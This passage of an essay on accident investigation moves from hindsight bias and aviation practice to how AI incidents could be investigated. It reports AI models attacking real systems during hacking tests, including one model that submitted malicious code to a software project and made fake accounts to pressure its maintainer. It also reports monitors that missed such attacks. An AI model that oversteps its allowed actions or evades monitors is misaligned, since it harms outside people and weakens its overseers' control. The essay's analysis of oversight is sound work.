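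Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students used a seven-point scale to rate the relevance of a statement in the account that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won gave it an average of 5.78, compared with 4.28 among those who didn't know the outcome and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. An investigator sorting through records after an accident also knows the outcome when judging the relevance of each warning sign.

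Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing it, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to predict the answers of others who did not know the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

People also misremember their own predictions once they believe they know the outcome. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered their estimates for events they believed had happened as higher than they really were. An investigator who wants to know what somebody expected before an accident should therefore prefer a note written at the time to even an honest recollection.

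Fischhoff acknowledges that some adjustment could be legitimate, because people can learn something from an outcome about how such situations work. A reader might learn from a Gurkha victory, for example, that the climate mattered more than they had supposed. But such learning can't explain why people misjudged what they would have thought beforehand.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small, so the large, successful study probably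 deserves the most weight. The effect may differ for professional investigators, who have months of evidence instead of 150 words. The extra evidence might protect them, or it might give them more material for a convincing story.

Investigators can stop too early because hindsight makes the person closest to the accident look careless. *Behind Human Error* describes an anaesthetist in charge of a busy weekend shift who committed herself and all her staff to urgent operations that were already waiting. This left nobody free for a major trauma case, which the hospital received once or twice a week. No such case arrived, and many at the hospital regarded her decision as typical. If a trauma patient had died for lack of an anaesthetist, the same decision would probably have looked like the cause. Investigators might then have stopped at her decision without asking why the hospital staffed its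 weekends so thinly.

The same problem affects anyone who grades an early diagnosis. Readers who know what was on the seabed will find the evidence for an electrical fault more striking than it was in 1990, and may wrongly conclude that the NTSB should have known better. Gopal and Krishnan's warning about working backwards from a known answer applies here too. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the long-term danger as overconfidence, because people who see no surprises in the past are unprepared for the many still to come.

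### The dispute over "root cause"

Some safety researchers reject the search for a root cause. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, writes that there is "no such thing as a root or primary cause", because accidents have multiple causes. He also criticises what he calls the bad apple theory, the belief that an organisation can solve its problems by removing a few unreliable people. *Behind Human Error*, which the physician Richard Cook co-wrote, warns that the label "human error" can hide conflicts between an organisation's goals, such as safety and speed.

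The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* discusses how the choice of which events and conditions to include is subjective, and how investigators who rely on such chains tend to discount systemic factors. Two investigators who agree on every fact could therefore choose different starting points and name different root causes.

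Flight 811 gives these critics plenty of material. The 1992 report lists a series of missed chances to prevent the accident:

- Boeing and the FAA never tested the original design well enough to discover that the locks could not hold the latches.
- Neither applied the lessons of the 1974 DC-10 crash to the 747.
- After the Pan Am incident, the FAA took nearly 16 months to order stronger locks.
- A clerical error at United removed an inspection step from the maintenance instructions, and FAA inspectors who checked only the paperwork did not notice.

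Several of these factors pass the counterfactual test about as well as the faulty switch or wiring does. With stronger locks, for instance, the electrical fault would probably have been harmless. Calling the electrical fault the probable cause and the weak locks a contributing one reflects how close each was to the event more than how much it mattered.

Defenders of the practice reply that an inquiry has to stop somewhere and name something to fix. A manufacturer that receives an unranked list of forty contributing conditions may not know where to begin, and may choose whichever is cheapest to fix. Congress also requires the NTSB to determine the probable causes of the accidents it investigates. And a specific claim has the advantage that evidence can refute it. The recovered door showed that the board's 1990 finding was wrong, but no discovery could have refuted a statement that many factors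 had combined.

That last point is a strong argument for naming specific causes, but not for naming only one. Hardly anyone denies that accidents have several causes. The two sides disagree mainly about what readers do with a report that singles one out, which is also what worries the pilots' federation IFALPA. Some safety researchers would have investigators look for possible improvements instead of causes. To test whether that leads to better repairs, researchers could compare countries that have dropped the word "cause" from their accident reports with those that have kept it, checking how many recommendations their airlines and regulators carry out and whether similar accidents recur.

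Investigators need a stop rule whichever method they use. Leveson's alternative is a systems-based model called STAMP, which the IChemE article lists with the domino and Swiss cheese models as predefined models that shape what investigators find. An investigator who uses STAMP to look for failures of control will find them, and will still have to decide how far up the organisation to look.

But investigators can publish the reason they stopped. In 1990 the NTSB could have written that bad latching was its leading explanation, that an electrical fault was still possible, and that the condition of the locks on the missing door would probably show which was right. Airlines would still have had something to fix, and the ground staff would not have waited two years for the board to withdraw its finding about the latches.

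## How AI incidents could be investigated

Aviation authorities have rules for the situation in which the NTSB erred in 1990. Their investigators publish facts before causes, work separately from anyone deciding who is to blame, and reopen a case when important new evidence appears. AI investigators could adopt many of these practices, and unlike crash investigators, they can copy the system that failed and run it again. But outside investigators depend on the company for access to the system and its records, and often for permission to publish.

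### What aviation rules require

Under Annex 13, ICAO's standard for aircraft accident investigations, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Other proceedings decide who is to blame. Each country must have an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator. The authority sends out a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final report within a year if it can. If the investigation takes longer, the authority publishes a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

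The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts, since they know the equipment best, but it keeps out their lawyers and insurers and does the final analysis itself. It can also subpoena records.

Annex 13 obliges a country to reopen a closed investigation if new and significant evidence turns up. The NTSB never formally closes its investigations. Anyone with a direct interest can ask the NTSB to reconsider a finding, but they must offer new evidence or show that the finding is wrong.

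It is hard to say how many errors these rules prevent, because the evidence comes from individual cases rather than controlled comparisons. Flight 811 supports the rule on reopening, since the NTSB replaced its first finding. It also shows the limits of independence, because the board was independent but still got that first finding wrong when it lacked the most important piece of evidence. The rules also don't stop people outside the official investigation from guessing. After the Spring, Texas crash, the constable told reporters that nobody had been driving, and the NTSB's preliminary report later undermined that claim.

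### Two first reports on the same model

In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems or people in two sets of hacking tests. Anthropic reported the first set on July 30, explaining that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation on September 9.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the other tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI deliberately gave it internet access, as it usually did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

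AISI's first report, on August 4, described the incident and AISI's response. Its analysis of the model's behaviour followed on October 23, after experiments in simulated replicas of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

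Anthropic said its July analysis was weak partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. AISI was also quick, but it avoided the same problem by leaving the explanation for later. Anthropic could have published the same facts on July 30 without the sentence about what Claude believed.

A report limited to facts can still be incomplete. Anthropic's July report listed three incidents, based on a search of about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed some transcripts with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside inquiry improved its own investigation. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as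 serious.

That result is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A reviewing model might dismiss a real attack for the same reason, although Claude did identify the Mythos 5 case in this search.

AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it was investigating a test it had designed, and it had chosen to allow internet access. So it helped that Anthropic analysed the incident separately and published on the same day. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being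 tested. A single joint report might have hidden that disagreement.

### Writing down the alternatives

Another safeguard is to list the plausible explanations early, along with what each one predicts. Anthropic could have written in July that Claude either believed its targets were simulated or was willing to attack regardless, and that clear signs of a real system should stop Claude only in the first case. Readers would then have known that the question was open until Anthropic tested how Claude responded to such signs.

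There is less evidence that listing alternatives helps the investigators themselves. Intelligence agencies teach a formal version, called analysis of competing hypotheses, but experiments have not clearly shown that it makes analysts more accurate. The NTSB knew about the electrical explanation in 1990 and still chose a different one, which was wrong. Listing alternatives may mainly help later investigators, who can see which explanations the first investigators never tested.

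### CAST and Google's misnamed cities

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is an investigation method that Leveson developed from her STAMP model. The investigator maps who controls what in an organisation, then asks what each person or team did, what they believed about the process they controlled, what information reached them, and why their decision seemed sensible at the time.

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) applies CAST to an incident at Google, where Barroso works on software reliability. Google Maps had begun showing the word "(balance)" after the names of some American cities. The word came from a US Census dataset, which lists Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)" to exclude some smaller towns within the city's boundaries. The dataset had passed Google's review. After users complained, staff corrected some names by hand and eventually restored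 the old data. This was not an AI failure, but AI companies face a similar problem when bad data passes their checks.

Google's original root-cause analysis found two causes. The review tool could not detect wrong city names, and the policy for importing data did not specify which states reviewers should check. Only six states contained misnamed cities. If reviewers had picked four of the 50 states at random, the chance of missing all six would have been

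(44/50) × (43/49) × (42/48) × (41/47) ≈ 0.59

They would have needed to pick 19 states for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Even then, they would have had to notice the names without help from the tool. Google's planned repairs, which included checking prominent cities and flagging unusual characters such as brackets, were more practical than a larger sample.

Barroso's CAST analysis added the beliefs and circumstances behind two teams' decisions.

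| Team | Contribution to the incident | What the team believed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset import | Did not update the policy to catch problems confined to a few places | The existing policy would catch any problem | Earlier datasets had been uniform, and this was the first census import with city information |
| Engineering | Took a long time to restore the old data | The problem did not require it | Nobody knew how widespread the problem was, and the two teams shared responsibility |

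The original repairs would probably stop another "(balance)". They would help less with a different fault in a new kind of dataset, and they would not speed up the response. Barroso also points out that a better review might not have been enough, because managers could have overridden it and published the data.

Barroso's comparison is somewhat unfair to the original analysis. He calls it purely technical, but it also proposed a team to review high-impact datasets, and an investigator using the ordinary method could still ask why the response was slow. Barroso does not report whether the repairs identified using CAST worked better. His example shows that CAST can lead investigators to useful questions, but it does not show that the method prevents more incidents.

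CAST would suit OpenAI's handling of its July 2026 outage, where one group knew about the agents' message board and another was repairing the package store. An investigator would ask what each group believed and why the information did not pass between them. The investigator could also add the AI agent to the map, listing its instructions and the results of its commands as the information it received, but would have to test the agent's account of what it believed.

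### What rerunning a model can show

One of Anthropic's four incidents shows why a single transcript can mislead. An internal research model broke into outside accounts, realised they were real and stopped. Someone who read only the transcript might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop. But when Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck.

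Reruns can also reduce hindsight bias, because a fresh copy of a model doesn't know how the incident ended. A human expert who knows the outcome can't reliably set that knowledge aside, as Fischhoff's experiments showed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to interpret these results as signs of a real system.

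These methods work only if the model still exists and investigators can use it. METR could not run the research prototype from the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators also need the environment where the incident happened. They can't responsibly let an agent attack the live internet again, so they have to build a replica, which the model may recognise. In Anthropic's replica of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took those actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but it is hard to know what they would have done with a real target.

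Reruns can also take a lot of agent time. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating one 100 times in full would take roughly 1,000 to 3,400 hours. Restarting shortly before the harmful decision takes much less time, but the earlier transcript still influences the model.

A rerun can show which conditions affect a model's behaviour without showing how the model came to behave that way. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reading of the evidence. It found examples in reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training had rewarded them. Adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced the bias, which may explain why later models improved but not where the bias came from.

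### Records and access

Investigators can only use records that somebody kept. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies put some information about an agent in every incident report and keep more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Type of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, with private details removed | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
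| System documentation and access | The exact version, public documentation and settings that are safe to share | Training and testing records, changes made in each version, and secure access for reruns |
| Tools | What each tool is, what it allows and how the agent was meant to use it | What the agent tried to do, what it received, any errors, and the tool's state before and afterwards |

Investigators of EchoLeak, the weakness in Copilot, could use the email, the prompts and the model's written reasoning to try to work out why the model complied. A record of Microsoft's changes would help them judge whether the repair addressed the right fault.

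Short retention periods are a serious obstacle to investigations. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending the period when an incident needs investigating, and keeping logs for longer where agents do risky work such as handling money. But an extension helps only if someone notices the incident before the logs are deleted. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. It still had the records, but a customer's records might have been deleted months earlier.

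METR published its own proposal on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It focuses on what investigators should ask and what access they need, while Ezell and colleagues focus on what to record. According to The Decoder, METR would have investigators ask what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people and whether copies of the model colluded. They would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

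The second group covers causes. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. For this, METR wants them to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, the developer would also remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see what changes.

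METR's proposal allows for narrower inquiries that establish basic facts first, as preliminary reports do in aviation. Splitting the work this way would be sensible because a company can often say within days which models and safeguards were involved, while questions about training may take months to answer.

### Who controls the inquiry

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. As written, these terms are much broader than the access OpenAI gave METR, which covered a limited period and excluded training. The first term is eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent, although the company says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

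METR's reports on Anthropic from that October and November deal with other questions, but they show how much the terms of such work matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

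Investigators had far more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

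The review with less access therefore gave readers more of its evidence. That may be unavoidable when the most useful evidence is also the most secret. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one is right. A later investigator could be in the same position as the NTSB in 1990, with a reasonable conclusion that critics have no way to check against the evidence.

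Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information has to stay private because it could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish their reasoning. It also bars them from holding equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

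Accident investigators often keep some information confidential. The NTSB has to protect trade secrets and does not publish cockpit recordings, though it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. The law determines what stays private, and the company under investigation can't shorten the inquiry. METR, by contrast, has no subpoena power or right of entry. Anthropic and other companies have pledged to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a pledge is less reliable than a statute when an investigator's findings are embarrassing.

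Publishing raw evidence can partly make up for this. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, so anyone can check its interpretation of what the model wrote, but few outsiders can repeat its experiments.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to report serious AI incidents, with deadlines that run from when the company learns of them.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline for the first report |
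|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, if the developer has signed the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
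| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours |

European lawmakers have moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 may produce few reports for some time. California's reporting duty is in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS would not qualify. The Hugging Face break-in might, depending on how one reads the part about deception.

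These deadlines make a mistaken first report likely. OpenAI published its fuller account of the Hugging Face break-in 36 days after its first, and Anthropic corrected its explanation of Claude's attacks after 41 days. In both cases, a report filed within 15 days would probably have contained the weaker explanation.

Whether a company must update its first report depends on where it files. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a company submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Under the EU code, companies update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California, a company may, but need not, amend its report when it learns more. New York's act largely follows California's law but has a much shorter reporting deadline.

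California asks companies for a short, plain description of the incident, without a cause. That is a good first report by aviation's standards, but the company doesn't have to follow it with an explanation, so an incident could stay on file with no cause recorded. By contrast, Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code required a root-cause analysis but didn't describe how to do one or what evidence to use.

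Corrections may also stay hidden from the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. A company could therefore correct its report to the state but leave a mistaken public statement uncorrected, as Cruise did with its statement about a complete stop. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Under confidential reporting, one agency can receive those facts while legislators and the people who heard the original explanation do not.

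### Costs, quick repairs and lawsuits

Thorough inquiries are too expensive to conduct for every incident. METR's limited inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for many inquiries of that size, but the money must also fund its other research. Aviation authorities put most of their effort into serious accidents. If AI investigators do the same, they should also investigate a few randomly chosen minor incidents to limit verification bias.

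Companies can't leave a dangerous fault in place while investigators work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, announced repairs while the company was still analyzing the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that these included tighter containment, new rules for outside testers and moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic also lifted its pause on external hacking tests of unreleased models before the full investigation ended.

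Most of this was reasonable, just as it made sense to strengthen cargo doors before anyone knew why one had opened. A properly isolated test environment protects outsiders whether the model is confused or reckless, but the right way to retrain the model depends on the diagnosis.

A quick repair can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a company must inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later search for causes. AI has another advantage over aviation here, because a company can save a copy of the faulty system and repair the original immediately. The copy needs to include the surrounding software and settings as well as the model.

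Lawsuits are a harder problem because they could make companies less candid. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's August report had described early warnings that staff saw but did not act on. Such details help investigators, but they could also help someone suing the company. OpenAI published the report before the suit, so the case can't show whether lawsuits reduce candor, but lawyers at other companies will probably review draft postmortems more carefully.

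US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages but lets courts use the underlying facts. Lawmakers could protect independent AI investigations the same way. Protecting everything a company writes about its own failure would go too far, because lawsuits can force companies to release records they would never volunteer.

Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents in the first place. A legal duty to keep the logs would help with this if it applied before anyone knew there had been an incident, but protection for a finished report would not.
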